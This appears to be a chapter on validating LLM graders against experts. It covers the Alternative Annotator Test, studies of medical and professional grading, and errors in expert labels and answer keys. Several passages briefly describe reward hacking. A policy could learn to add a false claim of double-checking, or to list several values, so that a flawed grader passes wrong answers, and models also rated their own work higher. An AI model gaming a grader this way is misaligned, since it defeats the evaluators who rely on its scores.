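Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into a pass-or-fail test of whether a grader can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, find out whether the grader or that annotator matches more of the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a success for both.
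2. Calculate the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the grader.
3. Subtract an allowance, epsilon (ε), from the annotator's share, because the grader is cheaper. If the grader's share is significantly higher than the result, the grader beats that annotator.
4. Repeat for every annotator, adjusting the significance tests for the number of comparisons. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

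The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 items the grader is closer to the other annotators 8 times, the annotator is closer 12 times, and they tie 80 times. Ties count for both, so the grader's share is 88% and the annotator's is 92%. If the result is the same for every annotator, the grader passes with an allowance of 0.2 or 0.15 but fails with 0.1, so the same data would justify replacing experts or skilled annotators but not crowd workers.

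Calderon and colleagues defend the larger allowance by arguing that experts are expensive and sometimes unavailable. That is a reasonable argument about cost, but a grader that passes with this allowance isn't necessarily as good as an expert. The results also depend heavily on the allowance chosen. Of the four models they examined, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

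Like raw agreement, the test can be passed by a grader that always gives the most common label. On one set of summaries, annotators had given 89% of items the top score for consistency, so a grader that always gave the top score would pass. The proposed remedy is to give more weight to items with rarer labels. If only one expert is available, the researcher can instead test whether the grader matches that expert better than non-experts do, though a careless or dishonest researcher could make this test easy to pass by recruiting non-experts who label badly.

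The original test needs the same annotators to label many items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the grader's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The grader passes if the replacement increases disagreement by significantly less than 10%, at the 5% significance level. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of graders that were more accurate than the human annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the more accurate graders.

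Since the margin is a share of human disagreement, the test gets easier to pass as people agree less. A grader that labeled at random began to pass once alpha among the humans fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2.

### What a sound study fixes in advance

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) took most of the necessary precautions in their validation study for *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They randomly chose three patient cases from each of 53 diseases or conditions. Three senior physicians who hadn't helped write the rubrics judged one model's answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's. The researchers scored the grader against the majority verdict of the three physicians, and each physician against the other two. When those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided.

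Random selection keeps researchers from choosing cases on which the grader does well. But this sample included three cases per condition, regardless of how common each condition was in the benchmark, so every condition counts equally toward the overall agreement. To estimate agreement on the whole benchmark, researchers would need to weight the cases by how common each condition is.

Experts should label answers without seeing the grader's verdict, because they may lean toward it, which would raise agreement regardless of the grader's quality. They also shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, since a famous name could make them more lenient.

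Zhao and colleagues validated the grader only on answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but used it to score ten systems. This is a weakness because a grader can be much better at judging one policy's answers than another's, as Fiedler's biology results showed.

Researchers should also set the rule for accepting a grader before they see the results. Zhao and colleagues would accept theirs if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. Their grader scored above that average. The second condition is a poor one to copy, because a smaller study has a wider interval, so a mediocre grader could pass more easily with fewer cases.

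Trying many prompts creates a similar problem. Omar and colleagues tested 201 pairings of a grader and a dataset with up to five prompting methods. No single method passed in more than 83 pairings, but at least one method passed in 95 of them. Some of the difference may arise because different prompts suit different tasks, and some is probably luck. A researcher can separate the two by choosing the prompt on one set of labels and testing it on another.

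Confidence intervals have to allow for related judgments. Zhao and colleagues had 1,296 verdicts on only 159 answers, or about eight per answer, and a grader that misreads an answer may misjudge it on several criteria. If errors within an answer had a correlation of 0.2, the 1,296 verdicts would carry about as much information as 530 independent ones, and an interval that ignored this would be about a third too narrow. Zhao and colleagues correctly calculated the interval by resampling whole answers, with all their verdicts. When several policies answer one prompt, the researcher should resample whole prompts, because the grader may err on every answer to a hard prompt.

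A study should also say who the experts were. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one grader's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowd workers. Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so random clicking doesn't explain the gap. But the crowd workers' ratings hardly varied with which system wrote the summary, so they could not have shown whether a grader could rank the systems. The groups differed in procedure as well as expertise, because only the experts saw each other's scores before a second round of rating.

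### What high agreement does not rule out

The example grader's 36 errors partly cancel out, so its pass rate is only 6 points too high. If all 36 were wrongful acceptances, raw agreement would still be 82%, but the pass rate would be 18 points too high. Checking whether the errors cancel out requires the signed error for each policy.

When the grader and the experts make the same mistake, it counts as agreement. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based only on human labels can detect these shared mistakes, however many people provide the labels.

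Agreement also describes only the outputs in the study. Suppose a grader accepts any answer that includes a claim to have double-checked the facts, and only one of the 80 wrong answers in the trusted set includes such a claim. Fixing this fault would raise raw agreement by only half a point, a difference that hardly anyone choosing a grader would notice. But a policy trained against this grader could learn to add the claim to every answer. The grader would then accept all of the policy's wrong answers, so its specificity on them would be zero instead of 0.70, while its agreement on the original 200 answers would still be 82%.

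## Graders tested against physicians, scientists and other experts, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed more than 80% of the time with people, mostly graduate students, who chose between chatbot replies to general questions. Researchers have since tested graders on medical advice, hospital records, student essays and professional work, using labels from professionals in those fields. Some of these graders agree with the experts about as closely as the experts agree with one another, while others agree with them much less.

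### From chatbot replies to professional work

Three well-known tests from 2025 came from OpenAI. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) built *HealthBench*, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Its grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts on whether answers met the criteria. Many physicians did no better against their colleagues' verdicts, which varied a great deal.

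*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers. Its best automated grader, built on o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83 on replication attempts that people had already graded.

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets, without knowing who had made them. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, and they agreed with one another 71% of the time. If guessing would give about 50% agreement, the grader's margin over chance was roughly three-quarters of the experts' margin.

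Early medical results were often better. *Artificial Authority*, a review of graders in healthcare, describes a test in which Croxford and colleagues had o3-mini rate summaries of patients' records on nine qualities. The model's scores had an intraclass correlation of about 0.82 with clinicians' scores, where 1 means that raters always give the same score. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for the physicians.

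*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that compared graders with experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. When experts disagree, the first measure counts a match with either side as agreement.

### Results side by side

Several studies from 2026 report both how well experts agreed with one another and how well the grader agreed with them. Zhao and colleagues and Hisada and colleagues, whose methods the previous section described, worked with physicians. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tested a grader on professional tasks that involve reading blueprints, charts and scans. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested a grader for AI agents that talk with patients.

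| Study | Experts | Whose outputs | Measure | Grader | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Mostly graduate students | Chatbots | Same preferred reply | Over 80% | About the same |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | AI models and people | Same preferred work | 66% | 71% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 physicians, 1,296 verdicts | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Macro-F1 | 0.930 | 0.904 |
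| Hisada and colleagues | 2 physicians per case, 997 verdicts | Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 | Macro-F1 | 0.851 | 0.756 |
| Singh and colleagues | 3 experts per task, 50 tasks | Frontier models | Same verdict on a criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *PatientAgentBench* | Licensed clinicians | Health agents | Scores within one point | 79–93% | 63–93% |

The graders beat the experts in two of the three medical studies and matched or beat them in the third. In MKA the grader did worse than the experts, although its 96.2% is the highest percentage for any grader in the table. How a grader compares with experts depends heavily on how much the experts disagree and on what the grader and the experts each had to match.

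### What it takes to beat a physician

Hisada and colleagues tested nine graders on answers to Japanese patients' questions. Every grader scored higher against the final labels (0.795 to 0.851) than the two physicians on each case scored against each other (0.756). But the comparison was uneven, because a review group had settled the final labels, while the physicians were scored against each other's unreviewed opinions.

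Against the final labels, the first and second physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, both higher than every grader. But this comparison favors the physicians, because the final labels came largely from them. When two physicians agree, their verdict normally becomes the label, and when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must match it. They disagreed on 24.4% of items, so however good they were, their average score had to be about 1 − 0.244/2 = 0.878, which matches their actual average.

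A rough calculation avoids both problems. If the two physicians were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, their 75.6% agreement would mean each was right about 86% of the time. The best grader would then be about as good as one physician.

An indirect check on the original English benchmark used 52 overlapping cases. English-language graders agreed with individual physicians less (macro-F1 of 0.667 to 0.674) than the physicians agreed with one another (0.728). The settled labels may therefore explain much of the lead in the Japanese results.

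Hisada and colleagues set their rule for choosing a grader before comparing the candidates. A grader qualified if the evidence showed convincingly that its score was no more than 0.03 below the best grader's. The rule excluded graders that often gave unreadable output or changed more than a tenth of their verdicts when rerun. Among those that qualified, they preferred a model they could run themselves, then the cheapest commercial one. They chose Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a single graphics processor, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on lowered its macro-F1 from 0.851 to about 0.82.

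Fixing the rule in advance mattered because the choice of grader could change the reported scores a lot. All nine graders were stricter than the physicians. On a 100-point scale, Qwen's scores averaged 4.6 points below the physicians' and GPT-6.1-Sol's averaged 21.9 points below, although the two graders' macro-F1 scores differed by only 0.056. Without the rule, a developer could have raised or lowered the reported scores by switching to a grader with a similar macro-F1 score.

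Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They scored both the grader and the physicians against what amounts to a majority vote of three people, excluding each physician's own vote when scoring that physician. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.930 (95% interval 0.915 to 0.945), and the physicians averaged 0.904 (0.888 to 0.919).

The grader did better than the average physician on five of the six stages of clinical reasoning that the benchmark covers. The exception was detecting critical errors, where it scored 0.906 and the physicians 0.930. Mistakes at this stage can greatly change a score, because one safety-critical error removes all of an answer's points. The study validated the grader only on scenarios built around laboratory reports, and not on the benchmark's standardized scenarios, which use the same grader and carry 49% of the available points.

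*PatientAgentBench* uses a lenient measure that counts scores one point apart as agreement. If clinicians used only the top three scores on a five-point scale, a grader that always gave a 4 would agree with them every time. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a panel of graders matched expert panels more closely than second human panels did. But the graders' figures come from 300 scored diagnoses, while the second panels rescored only 30 cases.

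### Close agreement on objective criteria

Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used tasks with an average of 71 criteria each. Each criterion states a value, tolerance or property the finished file must have, so a judge rarely needs to form an opinion. For each of 50 tasks, three experts in the relevant field checked one model's files without knowing which model had made them. All three gave the same verdict on 99.7% of the criteria.

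The grader was GPT-6 Luna, run as an agent that could view pages and run code to inspect the files. It agreed with experts on 96.2% of criteria, which Singh and colleagues report as 96.4% of the agreement among experts. The grader disagreed with an expert on about one criterion in 26, while two experts disagreed on about one in 500.

They also reported the two kinds of error separately, as most validation studies should but many don't. The grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. Its J was therefore about 0.91, and it would overstate the score of any policy that truly met fewer than 77% of the criteria.

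On the criteria that older models had not reliably met, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 56.6% and GPT-6 Astra 50.2%. If the same error rates apply to these criteria, the Rogan–Gladen correction would lower the scores to about 54.5% and 47.5%. Both corrections are smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is more than three points either way, so the grader is good enough to compare these models with hardly any correction.

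The grader sometimes passed an answer for mentioning the right value, even though the model had committed to a different one. In training, a policy rewarded for this could learn to list several values.

The 96.2% agreement also applies only to the more important criteria, because Singh and colleagues left out low-weight ones. They removed some redundant passes from high-scoring tasks, which probably lowered the agreement slightly, since the grader makes fewer mistakes on passes. Leaving out minor formatting checks could have raised or lowered it.

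A study at two Mayo Clinic sites had similarly good results on a medical task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* covers 1,285 exchanges between 112 patients and AIVA, an assistant that answers questions about surgery and other procedures. Compared with physician reviewers, the grader had a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 90.2%, for a J of 0.85.

Its overall agreement on a four-way classification was 93.1%, with an interval from 91.7% to 94.5%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the roughly eleven exchanges per patient as unrelated.

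### Marks for whole pieces of work

Results are much less consistent when graders mark an entire project or essay. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven graders mark up to 56 projects by undergraduate statistics students, using 22 rubric items worth 100 points. He compared their marks with those of the course's teaching assistants.

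| Grader | Average difference from assistants (points) | Correlation | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

GPT-6 Sol's average absolute error was also 48.1 points, so it must have marked nearly every project lower than the assistants did. Using its marks directly would fail most of the class. But its squared correlation was 0.37, close to the 0.385 in the running example, so PPI++ could use its marks to estimate the class average with about 37% fewer human marks.

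Which grader is best therefore depends on whether anyone will correct the marks. Opus 5.5 is a very poor replacement for an assistant but the most useful grader when used alongside one, where it could save 55%. Haiku 4.5 comes closest to the correct average but would save only 21%.

The assistants' marks may not be right. The assistants were marking students who were still learning, and may have been more generous than the strict rubric. The graders used a slightly modified rubric and had no record of whether the students' code ran. Without a second assistant's marks on the same projects, it's hard to tell how much of the scatter comes from the graders.

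In the Cambridge-led OpRaise study of 761 undergraduate essays, AI graders matched the examiners' grade band on only about half of the essays, and their marks bunched toward the middle. This bunching lowers the best students' marks and raises the weakest students' marks. Adding a constant to every mark can remove a harsh grader's average error, but it can't undo the bunching.

### Less favorable results from medicine

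Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six graders against experts on German hospital texts. They used only open-weight models because European privacy law restricts sending patients' data to outside companies. The six models date from 2025, so newer open models might do better.

The graders rated summaries, chose between discharge summaries and looked for clinical errors in letters to patients. In a case study, replacing the expert panel with a grader changed 57.2% of the ratings and 41.7% of the winners. The researchers concluded that graders cannot safely replace experts on these texts.

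The error-detection results also show that a single agreement figure is a poor guide to safety. Agreement with the experts was mostly high, with a median of about 0.84 on a chance-corrected scale, but graders caught between 13% and 90% of clinically harmful errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The version that caught 90% had the lowest agreement, at 0.52, presumably because it also raised many false alarms.

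When choosing between two discharge summaries, the graders reversed their choice for 17% to 34% of the pairs if the researchers swapped the order. The graders matched the expert majority 44% to 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first, but only 30% to 48% when it came second. Individual experts matched it 91% of the time. All the graders also tended to favor the summaries written by models.

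Pakull and colleagues report that graders diverged most from experts on the items where experts agreed most. This result depends partly on the measure, which compares the spread of the graders' ratings with the spread of the experts'. When experts disagree, almost any grader's rating falls within their spread. The graders' average distance from the experts' median rating, a simpler measure, shrank slightly as expert agreement rose.

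Two other studies from 2026 had similar results. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, Shi and colleagues found that ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI graders on real cases. Williams and colleagues compared five graders with clinicians on eleven criteria, and even the best grader reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria. Combining the graders into a jury helped little.

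The direction of the errors also varies. The graders in Hisada and colleagues' study were too strict, and those in *PatientAgentBench* were stricter than clinicians on every quality except task completion. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four graders on 50 answers to questions that lacked important details, and all four were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, though comparing them with the stricter clinician makes leniency easier to find. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a medical grader will be too strict, and needs to measure the signed error on the task at hand.

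### Narrow criteria and broad ones

Agreement between automated graders and experts often depends more on the criterion than on the grader. GDPval and MKA both cover professional work and use the same basic measure of agreement. In GDPval, where graders judged which piece of work was better, the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In MKA, where graders judged whether a file met a stated requirement, the figures were 96.2% and 99.8%. The two studies used different graders and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but differences within single studies support the same conclusion.

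*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had graders judge chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three graders had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, about the same as the best single grader's 0.75. For individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral", a yes-or-no judgment about whether the reply refers the user to help, to 0.34 for "Embellishes", which is a matter of degree.

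In Zhao and colleagues' study, the grader had a macro-F1 of 0.968 on clinical calculations and 0.848 on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly to the patient. The physicians' average also fell, from 0.962 to 0.801, which suggests that much of the grader's drop came from vague criteria and would remain with a better grader.

In other cases the experts agree and the grader uses a different standard. In the German study, experts rated how succinct summaries of clinical reports were, and every grader's scores differed from theirs by more than a point on average. Experts typically differed by about half a point across all the criteria. Clearer wording might help, but adding rules to the prompt made some graders worse on other criteria. An evaluator can distinguish the two causes by checking, for each criterion, whether the grader agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with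 each other.

For Bokov and colleagues' benchmark, six physicians scored AI second opinions on difficult cases, using a scale from 0 to 3. The instructions for the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, were then tuned automatically so that it would imitate the physicians' scoring. On cases kept out of the tuning, the grader's average error fell from 0.89 to 0.50 for patient management but stayed at 1.67 for the quality of the final clinical conclusion. The benchmark still used the grader for that criterion.

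A grader that scored every conclusion 1.5 could never be off by more than 1.5. The published errors include a penalty, which may explain part of the 1.67 error, and they are consistent with only six or nine physician ratings per criterion. Even so, the results did not show that the grader could judge conclusions. Bokov and colleagues still used its scores on this criterion to identify weak conclusions as the main weakness they measured in the models.

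Overall marks can also fail to reflect specific faults. Alexander made seven copies of a finished project and planted a different error in each, much as crowdsourcing companies did with programmatic gold. The seven graders gave the original an average of 95%. They gave 92% to a copy whose main result was wrong, and 93% to one that claimed a causal effect when its model could show only an association.

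The rubric may require small deductions, because each fault affects only a few of its 26 items. The clearest failure involved a copy that used made-up data and described it as downloaded, for which the rubric requires a zero. Six graders gave it zero, but Claude Haiku 4.5, whose average mark was closest to the teaching assistants', gave it 100%.

Breaking quality into narrow criteria makes verdicts more reliable, but the score then depends on whether the criteria are right. In one of Hisada and colleagues' cases, a user asked about chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 advised calling 119, Japan's emergency number. The answer scored 0.51 under a machine translation of the original rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the rubric that physicians had adapted for Japan. A grader could have produced this difference while applying both rubrics correctly.

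### Which outputs and which results get tested

Most validation studies, like Zhao and colleagues', cover a narrower range of outputs than the grader later judges. Hisada and colleagues' physicians labeled answers from three strong commercial models, but the chosen grader then scored 18 models, some with only 8 billion parameters. Alexander compared the graders with teaching assistants on student projects, but used them on projects by AI agents in the rest of his study.

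One precaution would be to spread the same number of labels over several policies, including the weakest and the strongest. Zhao and colleagues could have divided their 1,296 verdicts among their ten systems, with about 130 for each. That is too few to estimate each system's error rates precisely, but enough to reveal a gap as large as the one Fiedler found in biology.

Sometimes the grader also judges its own outputs. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* used GPT-4o and four medical professionals to rank answers from three models, including GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ratings differed markedly from the professionals' ratings. In Alexander's study, models scored their own final projects about nine points higher than other models scored them. A validation study that leaves out the grader's own outputs can't detect this bias.

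Researchers also choose which comparisons to publish. Most of the favorable results here come from teams that were introducing a benchmark and needed a grader they could defend. A team whose grader does badly can rewrite the prompt, switch models or drop the vaguer criteria before publishing. Many of the unfavorable results come from studies designed mainly to test graders.

Selective publication would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in the tasks. Benchmark builders can write criteria that a model can apply, while auditors often take hospital records or essays as they find them. Hisada and colleagues reduced the problem of selective publication by publishing results for all nine graders and the rule they had fixed for choosing one. A median of 83% from published studies is therefore probably too optimistic a forecast for an untested grader on a new task, especially one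 that calls for an overall judgment.

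## Disagreement and error among the experts themselves

A study of a grader can be no better than its gold labels, and experts often disagree about what those labels should be. The largest body of evidence comes from OpenAI's HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

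### What physicians disagree about

Borgohain and Mariathas first divided up the variance in the physicians' verdicts. Which physician gave the verdict accounted for only 2.4%, so few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the dispute rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

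The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between answers that they agreed about, since one answer may clearly meet a criterion that another clearly fails. When two physicians judge each case, the variance within cases is half the dispute rate. Here that is about 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.18. By this rough calculation, about 58 of the 81.8 points come from physicians disagreeing about the same answer, and about 23 from differences between answers.

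Disputes among physicians are hard to predict. The criterion explains only 4–7% of the variance in whether they disagree. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed significantly. A statistical model that used features such as answer length and criterion wording picked the disputed case out of a pair only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who wants to find the disputed cases therefore has to pay for second opinions.

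Missing information was one of the few factors associated with disagreement among physicians. A separate group of physicians had classified the uncertainty in the user's question for 8,526 cases. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases where the question involved no uncertainty. Compared with that baseline, they disagreed about as often where the medicine itself was uncertain (13.4%; odds ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.25), but more often where the question lacked context or was ambiguous (28.0%; odds ratio 2.55, 2.13 to 3.06). Physicians can agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unsettled, but they may assume different facts when the user leaves out something like a child's age.

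This is encouraging because a benchmark's developers can supply missing facts but can't settle open medical questions. Supplying those facts might reduce disagreement only slightly, though, since the uncertainty categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The analysis also doesn't appear to adjust for the criteria used, and questions with missing context may simply have criteria that are harder to apply.

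The data also can't separate lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency within individual physicians, because no physician judged the same case twice. Inconsistency could account for much of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reexamined breast biopsies they had seen before. For biopsies with atypical cells, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

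### Slips, unclear criteria and differences of judgment

An expert who overlooks a sentence or clicks the wrong box has made a slip, and would change the verdict on a second look. The remedy is to relabel the item, preferably without showing anyone the original verdict.

Relabeling doesn't help when experts read a criterion differently. If the criterion is "tells the user to see a doctor promptly", one physician may accept "this week" and another may insist on "today". Both will probably give the same verdicts again, so the developer needs to rewrite the criterion. Experts should then relabel every item it applies to, including those they agreed on, because they may have agreed on some for different reasons.

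Sometimes experts read the criterion the same way, know the same facts and still disagree, perhaps because some worry more about needless alarm and others about a missed illness. In these cases the developer should record the split, for example that three of five physicians accepted the answer. A grader that rejects the answer, as the other two did, hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

When two experts disagree, asking both to explain their verdicts will often reveal why. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are one-to-one ties, and it's impossible to tell from the votes alone whether either physician was wrong.

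### Errors in answer keys written by experts

Mistakes are easier to count in an answer key, because auditors can check it against calculations and published research. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists. Reviewers didn't have to verify a question writer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Later audits, in which the question writers could defend their answers, found 15.4% expert disagreement with the key.

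According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research company FutureHouse compared those answers with published literature and judged about 29% incorrect or misleading. The exam's organizers reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how many experts had to object. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had wrong or physically impossible reference answers.

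Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam, accepting 668 questions as released, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many repairs affected only the worked solutions, which don't count toward a model's score. The corrections raised seven models' scores by 8 to 12 points on the text-only questions, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The ratio of these gains implies that the changed questions made up about a quarter of the total.

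The ranking of the seven models stayed essentially the same on the full set, but GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the changed questions alone. A benchmark with many such errors could therefore rank models wrongly.

The organizers probably raised the error rate by keeping only questions on which leading models' answers didn't match the answer key. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the others. Nearly all 50 faulty questions pass the filter, along with 190 sound ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. The share of wrong expert labels rises in the same way when a developer builds a trusted set from items on which a grader and an expert disagreed.

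Ordinary exams contain fewer errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covered 73 multiple-choice statistics questions and rechecked those that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high school exam. One was a simple mistake that listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. This kind of search takes little work, but it misses wrong keys that match the models' answers. Zhai and colleagues also relied partly on models' answers, so their repairs may have favored the models slightly.

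Some corrections are open to debate. One question asked about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece, and how often the second model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers differently depending on how they do the calculation. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory. They classified the original answer as incorrect, but the problem may only have been that the question didn't specify theory or practice.

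### How wrong labels distort a grader's score

Suppose experts give the wrong verdict on 10% of yes-or-no items. The real rate could be that high. If every disagreement between physicians in HealthBench came from a mistake, and they made mistakes independently and equally often, each would be wrong about 13% of the time.

Even a perfect grader would then agree with the gold labels on only 90% of items. A grader that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agrees when both are right (81% of items) or both are wrong (1%), for a total of 82%. In general,

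agreement = 1 − grader's error rate − experts' error rate + 2 × share of items both get wrong

| Grader's true accuracy | Grader's mistakes | Agreement with gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 90% |
| 95% | Independent of the experts' mistakes | 86% |
| 90% | Independent of the experts' mistakes | 82% |
| 90% | Half are on items the experts also get wrong | 90% |
| 90% | All are on items the experts also get wrong | 100% |

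When the graders' errors are independent of the experts' errors, the graders stay in the right order but the measured differences between them shrink by a fifth. The order can reverse if a grader shares the experts' errors, and a grader that copies all their mistakes scores higher than a perfect one. Shared errors could arise because the grader learned from the same outdated guidelines as the experts. A developer can also create them by tuning the grader's prompt until the grader reproduces the gold labels, including their mistakes.

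Wrong labels are especially damaging when the policy is strong. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are correct. The experts reject 45 of the 50 wrong answers, but they also reject 95 correct ones, so 95 of the 140 answers they label wrong are actually correct. A perfect grader accepts those 95, so its measured specificity is 45/140, or 32%, and its J appears to be 0.32 instead of 1.

J doesn't depend on the mix of right and wrong answers when the labels are accurate, but it does here because some labels are wrong. A developer should recheck the 140 rejected answers first, since they contain 95 of the 100 labeling errors.

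### What a corrected score then measures

In their formal setup, Shen and colleagues treat the expert as an "oracle" whose label is the truth. PPI also treats expert labels as the truth, so it estimates the share of answers that experts would accept, even if some of their judgments are mistaken.

If a policy is right 90% of the time and the grader is perfect, the raw pass rate is 90%. Experts who err on 10% of items would accept 82% of the same answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). PPI treats the eight-point difference as the grader's error and lowers the correct score of 90% to 82%. More labels of the same quality would only narrow the confidence interval around 82%.

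The Rogan–Gladen correction can also go wrong if the developer reuses labels from an older policy, because the grader's apparent error rates depend on the policy even when the grader never makes a mistake. With the same experts and an older policy that is right 60% of the time, the perfect grader appears to have a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 86%. If a newer policy is right 95% of the time, a correction based on those estimates changes the accurate raw pass rate of 95% to an impossible 102%.

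Noisy labels also limit how much a good grader can reduce the number of expert labels needed, because no grader can predict an expert's random slips. For the policy that is right 60% of the time, even a perfect grader would reduce that number by only about 63%.

A developer who knows the experts' error rates can also use the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct for the experts' errors. In the running example, PPI gave an estimate of 64% ± 5.9 points. If experts err on 10% of items in each direction, the corrected estimate is (0.64 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 67.5%, with a margin of 7.4 points. Measuring those error rates would require a more careful review of some of the labels. The correction is unnecessary if the aim is to estimate what share of answers physicians would accept, because their opinion is then the target.

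### When more than one verdict is defensible

A single expert may also find both verdicts reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, attribute this to missing context and loosely defined qualities such as toxicity. Most studies still make raters choose one verdict, which hides how each rater decided between the two.

Suppose 100 people read a comment. Forty think it is toxic, 30 think it isn't, and 30 find either verdict reasonable. If those 30 all choose "not toxic" when forced to pick, the vote is 60 to 40 for "not toxic". Now suppose an automated grader, run 100 times, would give the same 40/30/30 split if "either" were allowed, but always picks "toxic" in place of "either" when forced. Its vote is 70 to 30 for "toxic", so it disagrees with the human majority even though its unforced answers match theirs. A grader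 whose unforced answers were quite different could match the human forced-choice vote and look better.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal raters' underlying views unless the instructions say what to do when several verdicts seem reasonable. They propose collecting response sets, in which raters mark every verdict they find reasonable. Whoever uses the labels can then decide how to handle ambiguity. In the example, 70 people could reasonably call the comment toxic, so a cautious moderator might remove it.

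One study compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small seventh. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in this comparison because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They varied the chance that a person who picked one verdict would also have accepted the other, over the range they had measured in the models. For the fluency of summaries, that chance went from 0.10 for one model to 0.53 for another. The experiment therefore shows that using forced choices can badly misrank graders, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real raters.

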